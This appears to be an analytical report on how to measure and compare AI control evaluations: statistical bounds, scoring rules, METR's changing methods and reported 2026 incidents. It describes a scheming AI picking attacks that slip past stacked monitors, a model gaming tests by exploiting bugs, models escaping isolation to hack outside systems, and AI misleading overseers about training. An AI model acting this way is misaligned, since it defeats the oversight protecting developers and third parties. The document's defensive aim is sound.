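To learn about other policies, the red team has to invent more of them. If ten teams each devise a policy independently and all ten policies fail, applying the zero-failure bound to those policies gives 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of the policies such teams come up with would succeed. Getting this bound below 5% would take 59 teams. Even then, the bound covers only policies that human red teams would think of.

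With a fixed budget, evaluators have to choose between testing more policies and running more trials of each. They could use 3,000 trials without a failure to show that one policy succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, or that each of ten policies succeeds less than 1% of the time. Testing ten policies is usually better if the main worry is an untried attack.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced these limits decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In civil aviation, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that a program met this requirement.

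They started with an observer who has no prior opinion about the program's failure rate. After t0 hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at:

t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

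Applied to tasks instead of hours, the same rule gives discouraging results for Redwood's deployment. After a million tasks without a failure, the chance of completing the next 200 million without one is 0.5%. After 20 million, it is 9%. An evaluator with good reasons to trust the system could start from a more favourable opinion, but then most of the final confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that engineers who test for only 1,000 hours and want a median time to failure of a million hours practically have to believe in that figure before they start testing.

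A good record with similar systems doesn't solve the problem either. If n earlier systems made by the same method all met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. After eight successes, that is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such a record with a long test with no failures would help, but not dramatically.

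In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to test a system that should fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing didn't help enough, because each of the last bugs could take many thousands of years to appear.

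*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) also examines a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a vote among them. In the paper's example, each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the system runs 3,600 times an hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Experiments had already shown that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

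Developers who stack several AI safeguards face the same difficulty. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. But if they make mistakes only on the hardest tenth of attacks, and each misses 10% of those, 0.1% of all attacks get past both, ten times as many, even if their mistakes on the hard attacks are independent. A scheming AI that could recognise the hard attacks would use only those, and 1% of its attacks would get past both monitors. Evaluators can't find that figure by multiplying the monitors' average error rates, so they have to test both monitors together against the attacks the AI would choose.

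Computing has since become much cheaper. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubts were now whether the test environment was accurate and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

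One answer is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly restrict what the AI can affect. If only 2,000 of the 200 million tasks gave it a chance to cause a catastrophe, a failure rate of 0.01% on those tasks would mean 0.2 expected failures instead of 20,000. The 29,956 trials without a failure would then be far more useful, provided they tested those dangerous tasks and the other tasks were harmless.

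## When do two results show progress over time?

A control evaluation's failure rate can change from one year to the next even if the safeguards stay the same. At least seven things can differ between two evaluations, and each can affect the safety score, the usefulness score or both.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A more capable model replaces the old one | More attacks succeed against the same safeguards |
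| The protocol | The developer adds a better monitor | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Red-team effort | The red team gets six months instead of two | It finds better attacks, so safety looks lower |
| The tasks | The new tasks offer fewer chances to do harm | Fewer attacks succeed |
| The scoring rule | Evaluators count any success in ten attempts instead of one | The failure rate rises |
| The audit budget | People check 2% of actions instead of 1% | The protocol catches more attacks |
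| The usefulness baseline | The new model does more work without safeguards | The same amount of work under the protocol is a smaller share of the total |

The same audit budget covers a smaller share of tasks when a deployment grows. In Redwood's imagined deployment, people audit one million of 200 million tasks, or 0.5%. If the next deployment has 800 million tasks and the company still audits one million, it covers only 0.125%.

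### Comparable estimands and valid measurements

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the estimands (the quantities the scores are meant to measure) are comparable and each score is a valid measurement of its estimand. The paper is mainly about chatbots, for which the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that red-teamers get the model to comply with.

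They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, the result would not show that the new treatment was better. Adding patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable.

What a chatbot test measures depends on what counts as a harmful response, which requests the testers care about, what resources and information the attacker has, and how the testers combine several attempts at the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the testers had drawn 392 responses to each request, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. For the other method, they had drawn only one response to each request. The two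 success rates therefore measured different things and couldn't show which method was more effective.

### How counting rules change a score

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. An evaluator could report 1% or 63% for the same model under the same safeguards, depending only on whether the score counts single attempts or sets of 100.

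The 63% figure holds only if the attacker has the same 1% chance on every task. If the attack always works on 1% of tasks and never works on the rest, the average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each task the attack has still succeeded on only 1% of them. Two systems with the same single-attempt score can therefore have very different scores over many attempts.

When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings that control how much a chatbot's responses vary, the average success rate on a single try mostly stayed at about 20%. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as responses became more varied, because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one.

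They also collected 50 responses to each of 160 requests without using any special attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% under a similar counting rule. The two studies used different scoring systems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of a sophisticated attack may come from the number of tries.

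A control evaluation must also specify what happens when the protocol catches the AI. For example, a 20% chance of shutdown on each attempt would reduce the 63% in the earlier calculation to less than 5%.

### Errors that differ between systems

Even if two scores have comparable estimands, the scorer may make more mistakes on one system than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as:

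expected score = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the scorer is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so it gives one a success rate of 60% and the other 46%. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the two measured rates comparable.

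Control evaluations could have this problem when a new model's sabotage is more subtle. If the true failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, but the share of successful sabotage that evaluators detect falls from 90% to 60%, they will measure a 9% failure rate in both years because the new model is better at evading the evaluators as well as the safeguards.

A score can also be invalid because the test items don't represent real harm. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the company's policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. A control evaluation would have the same problem if its proxy bad outcomes included actions that would do no damage in a real deployment.

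### What carries over from chatbots to control

Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument also applies to other kinds of AI evaluation. Both conditions apply to control evaluations, as do the effects of counting rules and of scoring errors that differ between systems, but there are some differences.

Their analysis covers attacks made by prompting a model. They note that methods involving further training need a different set-up. A control red team may well train its model.

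A chatbot tester can use the same attack method on two models to see which resists it better. In a control evaluation, however, the untrusted model is the attacker. If two evaluations use different untrusted models, a higher failure rate in one could mean that its safeguards are worse or only that its attacker is better.

A control evaluation reports the worst case among the attack policies tested, whereas chatbot scores are usually averages over many requests. A protocol tested against three attack policies may therefore look safer than one tested against thirty, even if the two are equally safe.

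The conditions matter less if the developer only wants to know whether a protocol has a serious flaw, because one successful attack can establish this without any comparison.

### Two kinds of progress

In this invented example, a developer evaluates its system two years in a row. In year one, its protocol fails against 10% of attacks. By year two, the developer has a more capable model, a new protocol and a new red team, and the new protocol fails against 12% of attacks. The evaluators also rerun the year-one protocol against the new model and red team, and it fails against 30% of attacks.

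| | Year-one model and red team | Year-two model and red team |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 10% | 30% |
| New protocol | Not tested | 12% |

Against the new opponent, the old protocol lets through 30% of attacks and the new one 12%. This improvement is safeguard progress. Net progress was negative, because the share of attacks that got through rose slightly, from 10% with the old protocol and opponent to 12% with the new ones. The new opponent tripled the old protocol's failure rate and the new protocol cut it by 60%, so the overall rate rose by a factor of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

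The developer can use safeguard progress to decide whether to switch to the new protocol, and funders can use it to judge whether control research is producing better safeguards. Net progress is more relevant to whether the developer should deploy the new model. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, the new system's failure rate is too high, however much the protocol has improved.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using motor racing. Engineers can compare two engines on a test bench under the same loads. A lap time also depends on the rest of the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so a faster lap can't be attributed to the engine alone. Safeguard progress is like the engine comparison, and net progress is like the change in lap time.

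The two-point rise in the example could easily be due to chance if the evaluators ran 300 attacks each year. They would need about 1,900 a year for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. The difference between 30% and 12% would be clear with only 300 attacks a year.

The conclusion that net progress was negative also depends on the year-one red team having found strong enough attacks. Suppose the new red team attacks the old model under the old protocol and succeeds 18% of the time instead of 10%. Then the old red team missed better attacks, and the year-one failure rate should have been at least 18%. On that evidence, the overall failure rate fell from at least 18% to 12%. Evaluators can discover this only by running this test.

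### Fixed attacks, fresh red teams and crossed designs

One way to repeat an evaluation is with a fixed set of attacks. Evaluators save the attacks from one year and run them against the next year's protocol. This takes little work and is repeatable, and any large change in the score must come from the protocol or the way the evaluators run the test.

Developers can fit their safeguards to saved attacks. If the failure rate on the saved attacks falls from 10% to 2%, while new attacks by the same model succeed 8% of the time, most of the apparent improvement won't extend to new attacks. Saved attacks also become outdated. They were the best that an older model could do against an older protocol, and a scheming AI would adapt to the safeguards it faced.

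*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' results on public and hidden tests in a 149-team contest for AI agents. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams, this was indistinguishable from zero (the plausible range was about −0.64 to 0.45). The planning result is better evidence, and it suggests that a public test can preserve much of the ranking but still give scores that are too high.

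A fresh red team each year is more realistic because it can look for weaknesses in the current protocol, but its effort varies. A second team might have more people, more time or better access to the safeguards, and would find more attacks even if nothing else had changed. Giving both teams the same number of hours only partly solves this, because a team with newer AI tools may get far more done in an hour.

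In a crossed design, evaluators test the old and new protocols against the same opponent, as in the 30% and 12% results above. A full design would also test the new protocol against the old model, to show whether the new protocol is better in general or only against the new model. If it let through 9% of the old model's attacks, it would be only slightly better than the old protocol, which let through 10%, and most of its advantage would depend on how the new model attacks.

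The red team has to try equally hard against both protocols. If it spends three months on the new protocol and a week on the old one, it will probably miss some of the old protocol's weaknesses, so the old protocol's measured failure rate will be too low and progress on safeguards will look smaller than it is.

Crossed designs require many more runs as protocols accumulate. Evaluators could instead rerun only the previous protocol each time and link the results. If the year-two protocol let through 60% fewer attacks than the year-one protocol, and the year-three protocol let through 50% fewer than the year-two protocol against a newer model, then the year-three protocol would let through an estimated one-fifth as many attacks as the year-one protocol (0.4 × 0.5). This estimate assumes that the 60% reduction also holds against the newer model, and errors in the individual comparisons can accumulate.

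Evaluators can only rerun an old protocol if they still have all its parts, including the trusted model and the software around it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in January 2026 when it updated its measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had never been near the frontier. A developer that wants to compare protocols later should therefore archive the old ones in working order.

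### Common tasks as anchors

School examiners have a similar problem when they set new exams every year. If the average mark rises, the students may be better or the questions may be easier. Examiners can reuse some questions from earlier exams. If students also do better on these, that is evidence that the students have improved. Examiners can also use the repeated questions to put the old and new exams on the same scale, which is called equating.

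Control evaluators could use anchor tasks in the same way. Suppose a year-one test has a failure rate of 10%, both overall and on 100 tasks that the evaluators reuse in year two alongside 200 new ones. In year two, the failure rate is 12% on the anchors and 20% on the new tasks, or 17.3% overall. Comparing the overall rates would suggest that control had become much worse, but the rate on the shared tasks rose only from 10% to 12%. The new tasks may give the AI better opportunities.

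The anchors must use the same proxy bad outcomes, scoring rule and audit rate in both years. They must also resemble the rest of the test. Anchors that cover only code sabotage can't show whether new tasks about persuading people are harder to defend.

Developers may fit their safeguards to the anchors, just as they may fit them to saved attacks, so the anchors should stay private. To check for this fitting, evaluators can add new tasks that closely resemble the anchors. If the protocol does much better on the anchors than on the new tasks, the anchors are no longer reliable.

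METR linked its old and new tests by rerunning older models on the new one. It had expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and had revised 53 others. On the new test, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, even though the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating because it considered the new test better.

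These changes made recent progress look faster. METR tracks the length of the longest task that leading models can complete, and measures progress by how many days that length takes to double. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old test to 131 on the new one. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. A reader who saw only the longer trend wouldn't notice that the choice of tasks had affected the recent one.

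METR had also moved to different software for running the tests. To separate the software's effect from that of the change in tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences were well within the wide margins of error, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with the old software. METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall change.

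### Usefulness at a fixed safety level

A new protocol can also be safer but less useful than the old one. Suppose that, against the same model, the old protocol has a safety of 0.92 and a usefulness of 0.85, while the new one scores 0.96 and 0.78. To compare them without deciding how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety, evaluators can adjust the old protocol until it also reaches 0.96, for example by making its monitor stricter. If the old protocol's usefulness then falls to 0.62, the new one keeps 16 percentage points more of the model's performance at the same safety.

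The red team has to attack the old protocol again after the adjustment, because a different attack may now work best. Evaluators should also repeat the comparison at several safety levels, because the old protocol might be more useful than the new one at 0.90 and less useful at 0.96. Decisions should use the comparison at the safety level the developer has to meet.

The usefulness baseline complicates comparisons between years. In the earlier example, a protocol that replaced 40% of honest outputs with a trusted model's work had a usefulness of 0.82. Suppose the next untrusted model performs 1.5 times as well as the last, but the trusted model stays the same and so performs 37% as well as the new model, down from 55% for the old one. If the protocol still replaces 40% of outputs, usefulness falls to about 0.75. But the developer gets more work than before, because 0.75 of the new model's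 output is about 1.12 times the old model's full output.

The falling ratio shows that the company now loses a larger share of what the model could do because of the safeguards, which may increase the pressure to remove them, but the absolute figure shows that the company is still better off than it was. Evaluators should publish both figures and the scores they used to calculate the ratio.

### How METR's scores moved with its method

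METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is probably the best-known attempt to track AI capabilities over several years. Its record shows how much a score can change when the method changes, though it doesn't measure control.

METR first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model should complete half the time. To do this, it fits a curve:

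P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted these curves. Its method had penalized large values of β, which made all the curves too flat. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the difference between them. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR could correct the old results because it still had the data from individual runs.

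The same post shows that better performance can lower a score. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which had made the fitted curve flatter. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thought this was probably because the model was very good at a few of those tasks, not because it had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR considered the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

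A larger problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents. The time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
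|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. And 270 hours is far beyond the test's reliable range, which METR puts at 16 hours or less.

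Control evaluators could face the same choice. Suppose a model makes 100 attacks, of which eight succeed by getting past the safeguards and another 12 succeed by exploiting a bug in the test. The failure rate is 8% if the evaluators count those 12 as unsuccessful, 9.1% if they leave them out, and 20% if they count them as successful. The 20% figure is right if the real deployment has the same bug. If it doesn't, the 12 attacks provide little evidence about whether the safeguards would have held, and the evaluators should fix the bug and run those attacks again. Whichever way they handle such attacks, they need to treat the previous year's results the same way before comparing the two years.

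METR also had to change its tests because the models kept improving. Its February progress report (METR, 2026) described even the expanded test as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a version of a public AI research competition and a test of conceptual reasoning. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that were much longer and more open-ended than the originals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

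Control evaluators should expect to replace their tests. If a protocol stops every attack that a test can produce, the test can no longer measure improvements. Evaluators will need to introduce new tests with harder tasks before this happens, while both the old and new tests can still distinguish good protocols from bad ones.

### When to evaluate again

Redwood's researchers proposed repeating the full control evaluation each time effective training compute increases fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. They also suggested running capability tests, which need far fewer resources, at every 1.25-fold increase, or about six times between full evaluations.

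The lightweight tests only need to detect whether the model is improving faster than expected. Their scores should rise and fall with dangerous abilities, but evaluators don't have to know at which score the model becomes dangerous. If the scores jump unusually far, the developer pauses training and runs the full evaluation early.

If effective compute doubled every six months, a full evaluation would be due once a year and a smaller test about every two months. Faster growth would shorten both intervals. If a developer scheduled evaluations by date instead, it could end up relying on an old evaluation after a large training run.

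Each full evaluation also needs a safety margin large enough to cover the model's improvement before the next one. In the earlier example, the old protocol's failure rate tripled from 10% to 30% as the opponent became stronger. If a fourfold increase in compute had the same effect, and the highest acceptable failure rate were 12%, a protocol's failure rate would have to start at 4% or less to remain acceptable until the next evaluation. Redwood's researchers suggested checking that the AI isn't close to getting past the safeguards, or that it couldn't do so even with extra advantages.

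This schedule assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. It would fail if a model suddenly gained a dangerous skill between two quick tests, or gained one that the tests didn't measure. The developer also has to know how much training has taken place, and Redwood's researchers pointed out that an AI might mislead people about this. They therefore treated the requirement to evaluate on time as another safeguard that the AI might attack.

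More training is one reason to evaluate again. Another is that the deployment has gone outside the conditions the protocol was designed for, for example by taking on more tasks of a certain kind. The old result then no longer applies, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What a report should disclose

Evaluators can't always make two results comparable afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often defined success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the accompanying code. The researchers had to run new experiments because the saved data weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

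For a later team to make a fair comparison, a control evaluation report should include:

- the exact versions of the untrusted and trusted models, and how the red team trained or prompted its model;
- the full protocol, including the monitor's threshold, what share of actions people check, and what happens after a detection;
- the red team's size, time, tools and access, and every attack policy it tried;
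- the tasks, including which ones come from earlier tests;
- what counts as a success, how many attempts the AI gets, and how the evaluators treat exploits of the test itself;
- how often the scorer misses successes or reports false ones, separately for each model and protocol;
- the model's performance with and without the protocol, as well as the ratio;
- the results of individual trials, so that others can apply a different scoring rule.

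Zhu and colleagues also want evaluators to state what they are comparing, which parts they hold fixed, whether the result covers one set of conditions or several, and which other results are comparable. For control, evaluators would state whether the result is about a protocol facing a particular opponent or about a whole system.

Information about the scorer is often missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between scorers that corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may differ for the field as a whole. The correction is especially important when successful attacks are rare. If two reviewers each label 95% of actions safe at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time, so 93% agreement would be only slightly better than guessing.

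A developer that wants to keep some of these details from its AI could give the full record to an outside evaluator, who could repeat the test later and publish the comparison.

No developer appears to have published a series of control evaluations that reruns old protocols against newer models. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, allow some partial comparisons because they include results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several earlier models were very poor at this when the monitor could read their reasoning. Opus 4.5 was significantly better, and Opus 4.6 was better still. This suggests that models are becoming stronger attackers, but a developer would also have to test successive protocols against the same model to learn whether safeguards are keeping up.

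UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview continues sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. This rate measures a tendency, while the SHADE-Arena scores measure an ability, so the two can't be combined into a single trend.

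## Do test results hold in real deployments?

A control evaluation measures how often attacks succeed in a test, but developers want to know how often they would succeed in real use. The two rates can be very different even if the evaluators made no mistakes. The test result holds in real use only if the real tasks give the AI no better opportunities to attack than the test tasks did, and the safeguards work as they did in the test. People also have to notice bad outcomes, and the AI can't have much longer to look for a weakness than the evaluators allowed for.

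### What has to carry over

Suppose the most successful attack on a protocol works 8% of the time in a test. The company then adds a new kind of task that makes up only 1% of the AI's work, where attacks would succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate over all tasks rises only from 8% to 8.2%. But a scheming AI that recognised the new tasks could attack only those and succeed 30% of the time. Small changes in the AI's work can therefore matter much more for control than for ordinary performance.

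Redwood's researchers expected the tasks to range from baking advice to changes in a company's central code. To avoid analysing every threat for every kind of task, they suggested that the blue team propose a few safety properties, such as the AI never gaining access to its own weights, and argue that these are enough to prevent a catastrophe. Evaluators then only have to check whether a new kind of task would let the AI violate one of them. The argument fails if the list is incomplete, and security researchers have made a lot of progress by finding attacks that a system's designers hadn't thought they needed to defend against.

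Another difference after deployment is that the company knows only about the bad outcomes somebody notices. Suppose a protocol lets through 4% of attacks in a test and 10% in practice, but people notice only one in five of the successful attacks in practice. The company will see a failure rate of 2% and may conclude that the test was too pessimistic.

Short tests can miss problems that develop slowly. In a November 2026 paper described by Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after several more questions. It recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. The paper is mostly about misuse by people, but an AI working against its safeguards would also benefit from more time, because it could learn about them and wait for a good opportunity.

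Even the software around a model can greatly change how it behaves. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up used for the public ChatGPT. A rate measured in one set-up could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. The finding is about what the agents tended to do, so it isn't evidence that the ChatGPT set-up would stop an agent determined to attack.

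### The design basis

Engineers handle varying conditions by giving a system a design basis, the range of conditions in which they have rated it safe. Redwood's researchers proposed doing the same for control protocols. In their example, an elevator's design basis is a maximum number of people or total weight. The manufacturer must show that the elevator is safe at any load up to that limit, and users must not exceed it.

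The nuclear inspectors' "design basis threat" describes an adversary. A control protocol also needs a description of the work, and Redwood's researchers suggested three limits that this description might include.

| Limit | What can go wrong beyond it |
|---|---|
| The rate at which the AI acts | The AI takes more actions before reviewers finish checking a sample |
| The number of tasks of a certain kind | The test was too small to rule out rare failures, so attacking rarely becomes a better strategy |
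| The share of actions that the monitor wrongly flags | Work slows down, and annoyed users may loosen the monitor or find ways round it |

Suppose a careful review takes two hours and the AI takes 1,000 actions an hour. The AI can take 2,000 actions before the review ends. If the company speeds the AI up to 5,000 actions an hour, it can take 10,000. An evaluation that allowed only 2,000 actions doesn't cover the faster deployment, even though the model and safeguards are the same.

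Redwood's researchers wanted evaluators to test the most pessimistic conditions in the range. Those conditions may be harder to identify for a control protocol than for an elevator, where the worst load is usually the heaviest. The protocol's worst case may be a combination, such as a high rate of work on a day when the monitor is raising many false alarms. A wider range makes the test harder to pass, but with a narrower one the developer has to retest more often.

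An AI company both builds the system and uses it, so the people who would benefit from exceeding the limit on tasks and false alarms may also be the ones responsible for reporting that they did. It would be safer for software to count both and stop accepting work at the limit.

Evaluators should run a new evaluation when a deployment leaves the design basis, when the safeguards or their settings change, or when someone discovers a kind of attack that the red team never considered. They should also test again if practice attacks show that reviewers are missing more attacks than they did in the original test.

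Developers already plan some repeat testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timelines as a common element of these policies, with examples such as testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Scheduled tests can catch changes in the model, but they could miss a change in its use, such as a company tripling an agent's workload between tests.

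A safeguard that fails in practice is another reason to repeat a control evaluation. After one such failure in July 2026, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI in effect treated its earlier approvals as expired, though the new assessments weren't necessarily control evaluations.

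### The incidents of 2026

The July failure happened during a test of OpenAI's models' cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure those abilities fully. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

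OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It also found that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. The analysis of causes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes safeguard coverage in internal evaluations.

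The incident is therefore evidence against the isolation, which was in place and failed, but it doesn't show how well the monitors work, because they were off. A control evaluation that assumed both safeguards were running would have described a different system from the one OpenAI was using.

Anthropic's cases had a different cause. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments that involved an outside company. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact, two hadn't noticed anything until then.

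OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did. Its target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website, and the model attacked the website, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario, as the SC Media commentary also reports. The model didn't have to break out of isolation in that scenario, because its operators were wrong to believe it was isolated.

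| Fault | Example from 2026 | What follows for a test result |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard failed | The isolation in OpenAI's July test | Any result that assumed this safeguard would hold is too optimistic |
| A safeguard wasn't running | OpenAI's misalignment monitors in the same test | A result that assumed it was running doesn't apply |
| The test environment wasn't what its operators believed | Irregular's scenario | The result belongs to a different test from the one in the report |

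An error in the test environment can bias a control evaluation in either direction. If the test contains an accidental way out that the real deployment lacks, the red team may succeed too often, which makes the safety estimate too low. If the real deployment has a way out that the test lacks, the estimate will be too high. The second error is harder to discover because no model reaches a real system during the test, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

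The incidents also bear on how to run control evaluations safely. Redwood's researchers listed safety among the method's main difficulties, since a red team may train a capable model to attack. The July test did serious damage even though no red team had told the models to escape. Evaluators therefore need containment around the whole test that doesn't depend on the protocol they are testing and stays in place when they turn other safeguards off.

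Good records reduce the number of results lost if a test environment is later found to have been faulty. The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its actual network access, the intended targets, and the settings of the model and safeguards. If a fault affected 40 of an evaluation's 600 runs, these records would let the evaluators repeat only those 40, when they might otherwise have to discard all 600.

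The commentary also calls for customers to be told about faults in any shared environment that their own tests used, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. This would matter for control evaluations too, because if several developers used the same faulty environment, their results would all contain the same error, and agreement among those results would be little evidence that they were correct.

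### Incidents as evidence of accuracy

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that isn't the failure rate of a safeguard. Most of the runs may have had no accidental connection to the internet. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 0.3%, more than a hundred times higher. The models also weren't following an attack policy, so nobody knows how often they would have reached real systems if they had been trying to. And if one faulty scenario produced several of the cases, they aren't independent.

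Incident totals have the same limitation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Even if the allegation is correct, 80 incidents could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many chances the models had to cause one.

None of these cases can show whether control evaluations are accurate, because the tests were meant to measure what models could do. They didn't produce a predicted failure rate for the safeguards to compare with what happened.

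A clean record in deployment wouldn't provide much evidence that a protocol works, because an AI that never attacks will have a clean record under almost any protocol. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, and a scheming AI would attack once. Under a protocol that lets 8% of attacks succeed, the chance of a deployment without a bad outcome is 98.4% (1 − 0.2 × 0.08). Under one that lets 50% succeed, it is still 90%. If the two protocols seemed equally likely to be in use beforehand, a clean deployment should lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to about 48%.

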